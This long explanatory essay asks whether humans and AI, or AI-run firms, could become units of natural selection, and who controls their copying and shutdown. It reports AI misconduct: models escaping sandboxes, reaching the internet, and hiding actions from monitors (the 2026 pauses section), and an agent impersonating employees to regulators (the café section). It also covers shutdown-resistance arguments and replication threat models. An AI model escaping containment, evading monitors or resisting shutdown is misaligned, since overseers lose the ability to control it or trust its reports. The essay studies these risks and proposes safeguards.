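*Autogenic transitions in individuality* puts this proposal alongside two others. Rainey calls a transition autogenic if a lineage produces a new component itself and then starts to inherit it as part of a larger unit. People made AI, so a union with it might be autogenic, unlike the union that produced mitochondria, whose ancestors were free-living bacteria.

Cancer is his clearest biological example of something that began inside a lineage and then evolved separately. Tumours normally die with the animal they grow in, but a few kinds, including a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils and a venereal tumour of dogs, spread between animals and have become evolving populations of their own. They are a poor precedent for a partnership because they harm their hosts. A closer precedent comes from laboratory bacteria, in which cells that exploited a group could also seed new groups.

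Large AI systems might never reproduce but still affect which people do. If most couples in a country met through the same AI matchmaker, for example, its suggestions would influence who had children with whom. People would then be evolving in an environment partly shaped by AI, but no composite of people and AI would have reproduced. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Rival systems would then depend on their users' birth rates, much as a religion can depend on how many children its members raise in the faith. But a religion that gains members this way grows without producing a second religion.

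AI lineages might instead reproduce and vary independently, then form partnerships with people. The fine-tunes on Hugging Face come closest to being such lineages today. Such lineages could reproduce far faster than people. One that produced a new generation every week would pass through 1,300 in 25 years. In that time, a variant good at getting copied into other households could spread even if it harmed the family it started with, as a gut bacterium can. Rainey expects such partnerships to need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners. A family could drop an assistant that harmed it, but only if somebody noticed. Rainey (2023) also warned in the magazine *Max Planck Research* that self-replicating AI systems could spread beyond human control.

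The remaining possibility is that AI becomes part of what parents pass on as they raise a child, as in the 2023 proposal. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. A beaver's dam may outlast its builder and help later beavers, but he would normally count it as part of their surroundings. The AI assistant is different because each child receives the one its own parents shaped. By this reasoning, a dam that only its builder's offspring could use would also be a candidate.

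According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's paper sets out how we could recognise any of this if it happened, but does not predict that it will.

### One system for everyone

In 2025, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg published a bolder scenario, in which a single AI system is embedded in societies worldwide. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, quotes them as calling this system "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Economic competition could produce it without anyone planning it, and it would probably change its own code in response to feedback. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes people supplying reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. The Santa Fe Institute, where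 Hochberg is an external professor, writes that people could become "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

Rainey and Hochberg think the early mechanisms are already visible. AI influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can reach. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. The more people rely on AI to remember and decide things, the harder it becomes to manage without it.

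All of this could be true without a new unit of selection, because a single worldwide system has no rivals or offspring. In his 2026 paper, Rainey himself argues that AI systems that persist without reproducing fall largely outside full Darwinian individuality.

Growing dependence on AI does not settle whether people and AI form a unit either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds to Rainey and Hochberg by separating five levels of closeness between people and AI. At the lowest, a person could stop using the AI without having to change how she thinks. At the highest, she and the AI would jointly maintain memories that either could revise and that guided many parts of her life. Shi considers the highest level "not established". A driver may be unable to find her way without a navigation app, but the app is still an outside aid. Shi asks whether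 a person and an AI could share a mind, which could happen without their becoming a unit of selection, and vice versa. Most of Rainey and Hochberg's evidence seems to bear on whether they share a mind, since it concerns how people think and behave rather than what they pass on.

### Fifty updates in a generation

Pairs of people and assistants have heredity only if a child's assistant resembles her parents' assistants more than other people's. That is difficult if the same company supplies most assistants and updates them all at once.

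Suppose Anna's assistant gives her 20 more reminders a year than the average assistant gives its owner, and each update preserves 90% of any such difference. After one update, the difference is 18 reminders. If the assistant is updated twice a year and Anna's daughter gets a copy after 25 years, it will have gone through 50 updates, and the difference will be about 0.1. If each update preserved 99%, about 12 of the extra reminders would remain.

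Providers also withdraw models altogether. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT about nine months after adding it, although developers could still use it in their own products. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop run by an AI agent with help from the startup Andon Labs. In a single year, the agent moved through three successive versions of Claude but kept its name and job, which therefore lasted longer than any one set of weights.

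Families could preserve more in two ways. They could download a model's weights and keep the file for 25 years, but the child would then start with a badly outdated assistant. Or they could keep only text, such as the assistant's notes about the family, and give it to each new model, so that the new pair would inherit something like a family diary. This seems more practical, and text is enough for heredity if it makes one family's assistants behave differently from another's.

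Children might not keep what they inherited. A teenager whose friends have a funnier assistant can copy theirs, just as she can pick up their gut bacteria. Rainey's law requires parents to pass on the contents of a device, but to keep the lineages separate, it would also have to limit what children could change or borrow.

The law would also have to say which parent's assistant the child gets. If the child got an equal blend of both parents' assistants, and everyone married somebody with an average one, Anna's 20 extra reminders would become 10 for her children and 5 for her grandchildren. Rainey thinks inheritance from a single parent would be more effective, as with mitochondria. But if only mothers passed on their assistants, an assistant would have no descendants through sons. Selection would then favour assistants that helped daughters have children, even at their brothers' expense.

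### How many children

Selection among pairs also requires that some assistants cause their owners to have more children than other assistants do. Rainey says phones already affect fitness by influencing people's health, travel and choice of partner, but he gives no figures on births.

The effect has to come from differences between assistants. If AI led everyone to have 1.5 children instead of 2, the population would shrink, but no kind of pair would become more common relative to the others. The assistants must also cause the differences in family size. People who want large families might choose assistants that are good at organising childcare, which would link those assistants to large families even if they had no influence on births. Researchers could test this by assigning assistants at random and counting births. They would also need to follow the children to see whether the inherited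 assistants affected the number of grandchildren.

Even a real and heritable effect would work slowly. With the same 5% advantage that the dishonest purchasing agents had, one kind of pair would need about 94 human generations, or 2,350 years, to grow from 1% to half of all pairs. In that time, the provider would have changed the model 4,700 times at two updates a year.

The effect could be much larger in a religious community that encouraged big families and gave every child an assistant that taught its customs. Children would inherit the customs, and the customs would affect how many children they had. But such communities passed on their customs long before AI existed, so the assistant might only make an existing kind of inheritance more reliable. Most of the differences would also be between communities rather than between families. Rainey worries that states and religious groups could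 tamper with what parents pass on to advance their own goals. If they succeeded, the children's assistants would match what the group wanted more closely than they matched the parents' assistants.

### Copying a company

Rainey argues in his 2026 paper that AI could give businesses the ability to reproduce, which they lack. If a company's routines, knowledge, and training and decision-making methods were all stored in a portable AI system, somebody could copy that system to a new place, where it would recruit new people. The new business would resemble the old one because the same system ran both. Unlike people, businesses would not need 25 years to produce a new generation. Competition could then favour the businesses that most reliably produced others like themselves. Rainey expects such businesses to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the system's routines.

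The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the related prediction that AI firms will "be selected-for in ways human firms simply can't" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, 2025). His January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* discusses companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems. He thinks most people focus on how clever each system will be and overlook what many of them can do together because they are digital. A company could copy its AI workers, merge them, or distil them, which usually means training one model on another's output.

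If he is right, that would answer the objection that firms copy too badly to evolve. About 81% of a company's distinctive traits would survive four generations if each new company kept 95% of its parent's, compared with about 6% if each kept half.

Suppose a café company in Dublin uses AI agents for ordering, pricing and staff schedules, and its owner copies everything she can to a new company in Lisbon.

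| Part of the company | What reaches Lisbon | What the new café still needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Exact copies of their prompts and notes, and of the model if the owner has its weights | Access to the same model, if a provider runs it |
| Sales records | Every figure | Figures on what people in Lisbon buy |
| Procedures | The full text | Changes to suit Portuguese law and local suppliers |
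| Licences and premises | Nothing | Its own permits and lease |
| Customers | Perhaps a few tourists who know the brand | Nearly all of them |
| Staff | Nobody, unless some agree to move | Baristas, and somebody to show them the job |
| Capital | Only what the Dublin café gives up | Enough to pay rent and wages until it makes a profit |

The Lisbon café can be offspring despite the missing parts, just as an acorn is offspring though it doesn't bring its own soil or water. But having to acquire those parts limits how fast such companies can multiply. Copying the files might take an afternoon, but if a new café needs $21,000 and the old one saves $500 a month, the old one can afford one copy every three and a half years. It could reproduce sooner with outside investment, but the investors would then decide which companies got copied, which is closer to breeder selection.

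The missing parts also affect how much the inherited ones matter. If the Lisbon café fails because its permits came late, we learn little about the Dublin café's pricing. Some of what the agents learned in Dublin, such as that customers want soup in June, may even do harm in Lisbon.

If every café company rented the same agents from the same provider and used them in the same way, there would be no heredity. Anything distinctive about the Dublin company has to be in its own notes, procedures or fine-tuned models.

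Copying and merging, which Patel lists together as advantages, have opposite effects here. If the owner copies the Dublin agents to Lisbon and lets the two companies learn separately, they can diverge, and each can pass on what it has learned to cafés of its own. If every night she merges what all her agents have learned, a good idea from Lisbon reaches Dublin by morning, and the two never differ for long. Merging is probably the better way to run a business, but it makes the cafés parts of one growing company rather than a population of parents and offspring. Selection could then act only among companies that did not share what they learned with one another.

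AI could also change who can found a rival firm. When lawyers leave a firm, they take its routines with them in their heads. A barista who only follows an AI agent's instructions would learn less about running a café, so she would have less to copy if she left. Someone with access to the agents' files could take nearly everything. The staff as a whole would then be less able to reproduce the business independently, even without a non-compete clause.

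### Shops and cafés under AI management

Several trials have tested whether AI can run a small business. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Anthropic reports that the shop failed to make money. Claudius did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when almost all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days, and a business that does not retain such changes has little to pass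 on.

The shop improved later in 2025 with newer models and better tools, and it rarely had a losing week. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, and it compares such procedures to institutional memory. Written procedures are easy to copy, which would help anyone who wants to copy an AI-run business. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

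Claudius also opened shops in New York and London, but these were more like branches than offspring, since Claudius ran them too and they opened because Anthropic's staff there wanted them. People still had to approve every purchase. When Claudius tried to recruit a security officer for $10 an hour, an employee had to point out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's legal minimum.

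Andon Labs gave its later agents more freedom. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent named Luna, which had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Blooloop reports that Luna also had a company credit card and could watch the shop through security cameras. Luna found painters online, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) describes the attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves while Luna handles prices and suppliers. Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and ordered too much stock, including candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026).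 It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an AI agent based on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it took 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. The title overstates the café's success. By the time of the Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. According to UNB, the original budget was more than $21,000 and much of it went on setting up, so the café was not necessarily losing money at that rate every month.

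*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's purchases. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in an oven, where they would probably have exploded. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators. A copied company needs new permits wherever it goes, so dealing with officials is one of the abilities its agents would need most.

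Luna and Mona both bought things they didn't need, possibly because today's language models tend to order too much. Andon Labs signed the café's lease and put Mona in charge of it, so the café is not the shop's offspring and could not have inherited the habit from it.

All these trials tested whether AI could run a business, but not whether the business could reproduce. To test reproduction, Andon Labs could let ten shops develop their own notes and procedures for a year, copy each shop's files to two new sites, and give all the new shops the same model and budget. If the new shops resembled their own parents more than they resembled the other nine original shops, the differences between shops would be heritable. Andon Labs could then let the shops pay for copies out of their profits and see whether the inherited differences affected how many copies each shop made.

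### The mitochondrion

People might not be in charge of a composite that did reproduce. In Rainey's account, complex cells began as a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and regulates the rest of the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, has lost most of its genes and is under the nucleus's control.

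Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on composites of people and AI would favour whatever arrangement left the most offspring. Hochberg, who is less worried, told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since in many of life's great transitions the parts lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable organisms. However, the cell's greater stability did not obviously benefit the bacterium that became the mitochondrion.

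People may not stay in control of AI even if it needs them. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* defines interdependence as the sharing of functions that partners need to grow and survive. An animal cell and its mitochondria are interdependent in this sense, but the nucleus has most of the control. Similarly, a café company may need baristas for as long as it sells coffee, yet give them no say in how it is run.

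The origin of the eukaryotic cell is much weaker evidence that AI would be the partner in control. People should keep control if we compare them to the archaeon, since it took in the other partner and its lineage stayed in control, but AI should have it if we compare AI to the nucleus because it handles information. Rainey and Hochberg's division of labour fits the cell only loosely, because they have people supplying both energy and reproduction, while mitochondria supply energy but do not reproduce the cell.

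The mitochondrion also lost its genes over very many generations, as cells that had lost a few more kept dividing. Nothing comparable has happened to people who work with AI. A barista who lets an agent order the milk may forget how to do it, but she can learn again, and her children won't inherit the loss. People can also take orders from a machine without being part of a new unit of selection. Luna already hires people and sets their hours, but unlike a mitochondrion, which cannot go back to living alone, its two employees can resign and work elsewhere.

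## Who controls copying, change and shutdown

Luna's two employees can resign, but only Andon Labs can switch Luna off. This arrangement is simple enough for one shop, but if a thousand copies of the shop had a thousand owners, no single owner could switch them all off, and some owners might keep making more copies.

Someone who fully controls a unit of selection can decide which new variants arise (change), which variants multiply (copying) and which existing variants end (shutdown). A dog breeder has all three powers, because she decides which dogs mate, how many litters they have and which dogs to put down. People have little power over wild rats beyond an unreliable ability to kill them.

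In the table, a closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

| | Who can change it | Who can copy it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Its managers, and staff who work out their own methods | Its owners, and employees who leave to found a rival | Its owners, its creditors and the courts |
| Platform | Its owner, while sellers vary their own shops | Its owner, or a founder who imitates it | Its owner, and regulators or courts within their own territory |
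| Closed model line | Its developer, and customers as far as the developer lets them | Its developer, usually on a cloud company's servers | Its developer, and governments with authority over the developer |
| Open-weight model | Anyone with the file and enough computing power | Anyone with the file | Each user, but only on computers that user controls |
| Largely automated firm | Its owner, the model's provider and perhaps its agents | Its owner, if providers and investors cooperate | Its owner, the model's provider and the courts |

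The owner of an automated firm shares control over copying, change and shutdown with the company that supplies its model. An update to the model changes the firm, and if the supplier withdraws the model, the owner has to find another or close. Agents may also gain some power to change the firm, for instance by rewriting the notes that the next branch will inherit. Sellers on a platform are in a similar position to the firm's owner, though portability rights make it a little easier for them to start again elsewhere.

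### When a power is hard to use

A café owner may have the right to switch off her purchasing agent but be unable to afford it. If nobody on her staff has ordered milk for two years, they will have to relearn which suppliers deliver on Sundays. If the agent saves her $500 a month by misleading suppliers, switching it off also costs her $6,000 a year, while her competitors keep their savings. She also has no reason to switch it off until she finds out that it is misleading them.

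Stopping every copy of something is harder still. Boudry points out in Quillette that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. An AI system might also resist shutdown. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. But Boudry thinks this argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

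### The pauses of 2026

Two leading developers used their power to pause some of their own work in 2026. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, and had moved resources into safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Also in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

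In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

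OpenAI said that none of the agents had found an easy route to the internet that also hid them from its monitors. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found an exploit earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A developer that cannot see what its agents are doing may not know when to stop them or whether they have stopped.

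The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop making new variants for a few weeks despite strong competition, but weaker evidence that it could stop for a year or withdraw a model that thousands of businesses relied on. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is reasonable for one developer, because pausing alone might let a less careful one take the lead. But if two evenly matched developers both follow the rule, neither will pause, even if each is willing to stop as long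 as the other does. Anthropic's partial pause in August came after the change, so a weaker pledge doesn't rule out stopping when something goes wrong.

### Who can overrule the managers

Both companies have bodies that could stop a model line against their managers' wishes. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But halting a release does not by itself stop a model running inside the company, where September's incident happened. To stop such a model, the committee might need the board's support.

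Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The directors they elect could order managers to switch off a model, and could replace a chief executive who refused, but the trustees cannot switch off a model themselves. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) discloses that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

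A board's formal power may be worth little if staff oppose its use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. A board that ordered a long shutdown of a model could face the same threat, although the OpenAI dispute was not about a shutdown. The board would also depend on staff to tell it that there was a problem.

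### What open weights change

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its control over them. It can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete the files that other people have saved. Anyone with those files can copy them, and anyone who also has enough computing power can retrain the model, for example to remove its safeguards.

Open models therefore limit how long a developer can keep an ability out of circulation by withholding a closed model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If that gap held and a developer refused to release a dangerous model, people could download a comparable one roughly three months later. The delay might be longer, because developers of open models often train them on the output of closed models, which they cannot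 do with an unreleased one. The gap may also be different for the particular ability that makes a model dangerous.

Copying a model's files is much easier than running the model. A large model needs expensive chips, and many users rent them from cloud companies, which could refuse to host a particular model. As smaller models improve and more people own powerful computers, cloud companies will have less power to stop people from running a model.

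### Bostrom's case for coordination

Even people who control copying, change and shutdown may lose out if they use that control to protect something unprofitable. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that play, music, friendship and consciousness, which evolved in humans, might not survive among minds that can copy and redesign themselves. He imagines minds that hand over one task after another to efficient, specialised modules until the economy is enormously productive and nobody in it is conscious.

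Suppose two lineages of such minds start out equal. One reinvests everything and doubles every year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on music and friendship, so it grows by 90% a year. After 90 years, the second lineage makes up about 1% of the total, although nobody has attacked it or forbidden music.

No single owner or country could prevent this by holding back, because others would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed. For example, a world authority could tax the lineage that never stops working and give the money to the one that rests. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" a singleton. A singleton could prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it could be a world democracy or a dictatorship.

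The main objection is that competition may be too weak or too brief to eliminate what people value. Shulman, who imagined the superorganisms made of copied minds, later argued in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) that lineages with good values need not spread much more slowly than others. A patient lineage could reinvest everything while there was still territory to claim, and enjoy its music after securing its share. If the two lineages grew by 2% and 1.8% a year, the music lovers would take about 2,300 years to fall to 1% of the total.

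Putting off music until the competition ends works only if the lineage still values it then. Accurate copying helps preserve that value, but a variant that keeps saving and no longer values music is at no disadvantage, while one that starts enjoying itself early falls behind. The strength of Bostrom's argument therefore depends on how fast lineages grow, how faithfully they pass on their values and whether the competition ever ends, none of which is known.

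### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of institutions that no longer need their work, even if those institutions don't reproduce and no AI system seizes power. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. A coffee chain has to keep its baristas reasonably content because they can strike, and a government that relies on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If AI does the work, a strike costs the chain nothing, and the government can collect its taxes from a few automated firms.

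Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and expect losses in one to make losses in the others more likely. In culture, for example, customs that left people unable or unwilling to work would once have made a society poor. If AI keeps the economy running anyway, such customs can spread without making the society poor. The argument requires only selection by persistence or growth, since the firms and states that depend least on people could last longer or get bigger.

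*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the main objection, that some people would keep control. People would stop earning wages, but shareholders would still own the firms and receive the income. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and would have strong reason to cooperate to prevent it. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among people, unless the AI systems are misaligned (pursuing aims their owners do not share). The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

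The essay also makes the best case it can for the opposite view. Suppose 20 leading AI companies, in several rival blocs, sell systems that are useful but spend some of their resources on worthless aims of their own. People who let these systems act freely get ahead of their neighbours. More cautious people start fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks, and some of them talk themselves out of their caution to keep up. This is selection by growth, and it could leave everyone with less control even though each person gained an advantage by joining in. This scenario is less reassuring than the essay's main argument because it could happen even if the people in charge were intelligent and well informed.

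If the objection is right, a few hundred shareholders would be in control rather than machines, but that may make little difference to most people, such as a barista who owns no shares.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who argues that a technology makes new things possible but people decide whether to do them. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people will act on what they think is coming. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions listen to people because they need them, strikes and boycotts will be most effective while firms still depend on the work and spending that people can withhold. Opponents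 would therefore have more leverage if the conflict came early.

Another proposed remedy is to give everyone an AI representative loyal to them alone. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, supports this but expects companies and governments to have better ones. Today a company's thinking is limited by the people it employs, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. A cheap personal model would probably lose to a corporate one with far more computing power. A company's agents could also share information and coordinate, while the agents of a million individuals would have different aims. He bets that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you", which fits Rainey's expectation that AI will let businesses reproduce. Kulveit therefore thinks people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

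### Restricting replication

Müller and colleagues propose restricting how AI systems replicate, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. They put the most weight on restricting replication. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they believe people must keep central control over AI reproduction, and that this control must be "absolute and complete" because imperfect control selects for systems that evade it.

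Partial control may still help a good deal. Suppose 100 copies of an agent escape, and each makes an average of 0.8 new copies before somebody deletes it. The lineage will produce about 400 more copies and then die out. If one new copy in a thousand has a heritable change that lets it copy itself faster than people can delete it, there is about a 33% chance that at least one such copy will appear before the lineage dies out. If tighter control reduces the average to 0.5, the lineage will produce only about 100 more copies, and the chance falls below 10%. If the average is above one, however, the lineage will probably keep growing and producing new variants until something else stops it.

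Changing the selection pressures can also work without being perfect. In the earlier example of dishonest purchasing agents, catching 5% of them in each round was enough to cancel their advantage. This approach needs no central authority over copying, but suppliers must be able to detect dishonesty.

### Lineage records and release thresholds

Rana and Singh want regulators to check whether a system has the five properties that could turn it into a lineage, such as the ability to start new copies of itself. They call for measurable thresholds but do not propose numbers for them. A yes-or-no test for each property would catch many ordinary products. A café's ordering agent might start helper agents, update its notes, compete with other products and use a browser, but its helpers might disappear within minutes without passing anything on. Regulators could exclude such cases by measuring how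 many lasting copies each copy makes and whether those copies inherit their parent's distinctive traits.

The check could also come too early, because an open-weight model may have none of the five properties when its developer publishes it and gain all five later, when a hobbyist connects it to a memory, a browser and a rented server.

Rana and Singh would also make developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, settings, fine-tuned parts, merges, and the models used to score answers in training. Suppose a coffee chain discovers that one branch's assistant has been misleading suppliers. If its records show that 12 branches copied that assistant's notes and 30 more copied theirs, the chain can correct 43 assistants instead of investigating thousands. The records would also let researchers test whether deceptive variants have more descendants than honest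 ones.

Records of descent are reliable only if people keep them carefully, as the shrinking model descriptions on Hugging Face suggest. An employee who pastes a useful paragraph from one agent's notes into another's may leave no trace. Even a complete record of descent helps only if someone can stop the variants it lists.

For that reason, Rana and Singh pair the records with conditions for release. An agent could not rent cloud servers on its own or deploy itself unsupervised. It would run in a sandbox, and an independent party would log its riskier actions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its issuer could revoke, although revoking it would stop only copies on computers that checked the signature. Developers would also have to run tests, chosen in advance, to see whether the agent still let itself be shut down in unfamiliar situations.

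In September, OpenAI's agents got out of sandboxes the company had built to hold them, which is a reason to combine these conditions. The ban on renting servers looks the most useful against self-copying, because cloud companies could enforce it even when an agent's developer had been careless.

### If one body controls the copying

Complete central control would be dangerous too. If AI agents did most of the work in a country, whoever decided which agents could multiply would have power over every business, newspaper and police force there. Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, we should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. A permanent dictatorship would also be among the worst outcomes, so the same reasoning counts against giving anyone unchecked control of copying. A single controller would have no rivals either, so nobody with a better policy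 could displace it if it made a mistake.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the small number of companies and states leading in AI as one reason for optimism about coordination. But the fewer people who have to agree to a pause, the more power each of them has. Open weights spread power more widely, because no company or government can withdraw a model that thousands of people have saved, but this also means nobody can stop the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

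Copying can be restricted without giving one body all three powers. Suppose five independent bodies review each new variant, and any of them can stop it. If each misses a dangerous variant 20% of the time, all five will miss it only about three times in 10,000. But if each wrongly stops a harmless variant 5% of the time, at least one will stop it about 23% of the time. The bodies would also have to be independent in practice, because if they all relied on the developer's own tests, they would tend to miss the same things.

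The power to shut down a model is safer to share widely than the power to copy it, because people can restart a model they stopped by mistake but cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers. An official might still shut down the agents of a friend's competitor as a favour, so the owner would need a court that could order them restarted.

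## Who answers for what such a unit does

Responsibility needs a separate test, because evolving by natural selection does not make something responsible for what it does. A flu virus is a unit of selection and can kill people, but blaming it would be pointless because it cannot consider whether to kill them. We might instead blame a laboratory that let it escape. A coffee company can owe its suppliers money and deserve criticism for cheating them, even if it has never had offspring.

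### When a group is responsible

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed such a test for groups in *Group Agency* (2011). The group must first be an agent, with beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that some groups really are agents. He thinks we should provisionally accept whatever our best explanations require, and economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit. The pedestrians on a street do not qualify, because treating them as one agent explains nothing.

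A group's decision can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose a coffee chain's three directors agree to switch off their AI purchasing agent if it has misled suppliers and the chain can manage without it.

| | Has it misled suppliers? | Can the chain manage without it? | Should the chain switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
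| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two reasons and then apply their rule, the chain switches the agent off, although two of the three think it should stay on. This is one reason List and Pettit deny that we can always reduce a group's decisions to those of its members.

A dog is an agent too, but we don't hold dogs morally responsible. List and Pettit therefore add three conditions:

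- moral agency, meaning that the group can judge whether its options are right or wrong and act on those judgements
- knowledge, meaning that it has the information it needs to do so, or reasonable access to it
- control, meaning that it can choose between its options

A company with a working ethics committee can meet these conditions. If a supplier complains that the company has treated her unfairly, the committee can consider her reasons and change the company's policy. List thinks regulators should allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have procedures like this.

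In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Belgium, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody faced legal consequences that seemed to match the harm. Pettit uses the case to argue for blaming the company itself. He thinks that if only individuals could be responsible, there would be a responsibility gap, where no person or organisation could fairly be held responsible for a harm.

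*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, treats the same disaster as a problem of working out each person's share of responsibility. The crew member who was asleep and left the doors open, whoever failed to check them, and the ship's designers were all partly responsible. That seems right, but the shares might add up to less blame than the harm deserves. It is also much easier for a victim's family to sue one company than to prove what each of a dozen people did wrong.

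### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create a gap for a different reason. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do. An operator who uses it as specified knows what to expect and is responsible for the results. If the machine doesn't meet the specification, the maker is responsible. But a machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what it will do.

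One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the delay doesn't mean the lift is broken. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for it, though he allows that the maker might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

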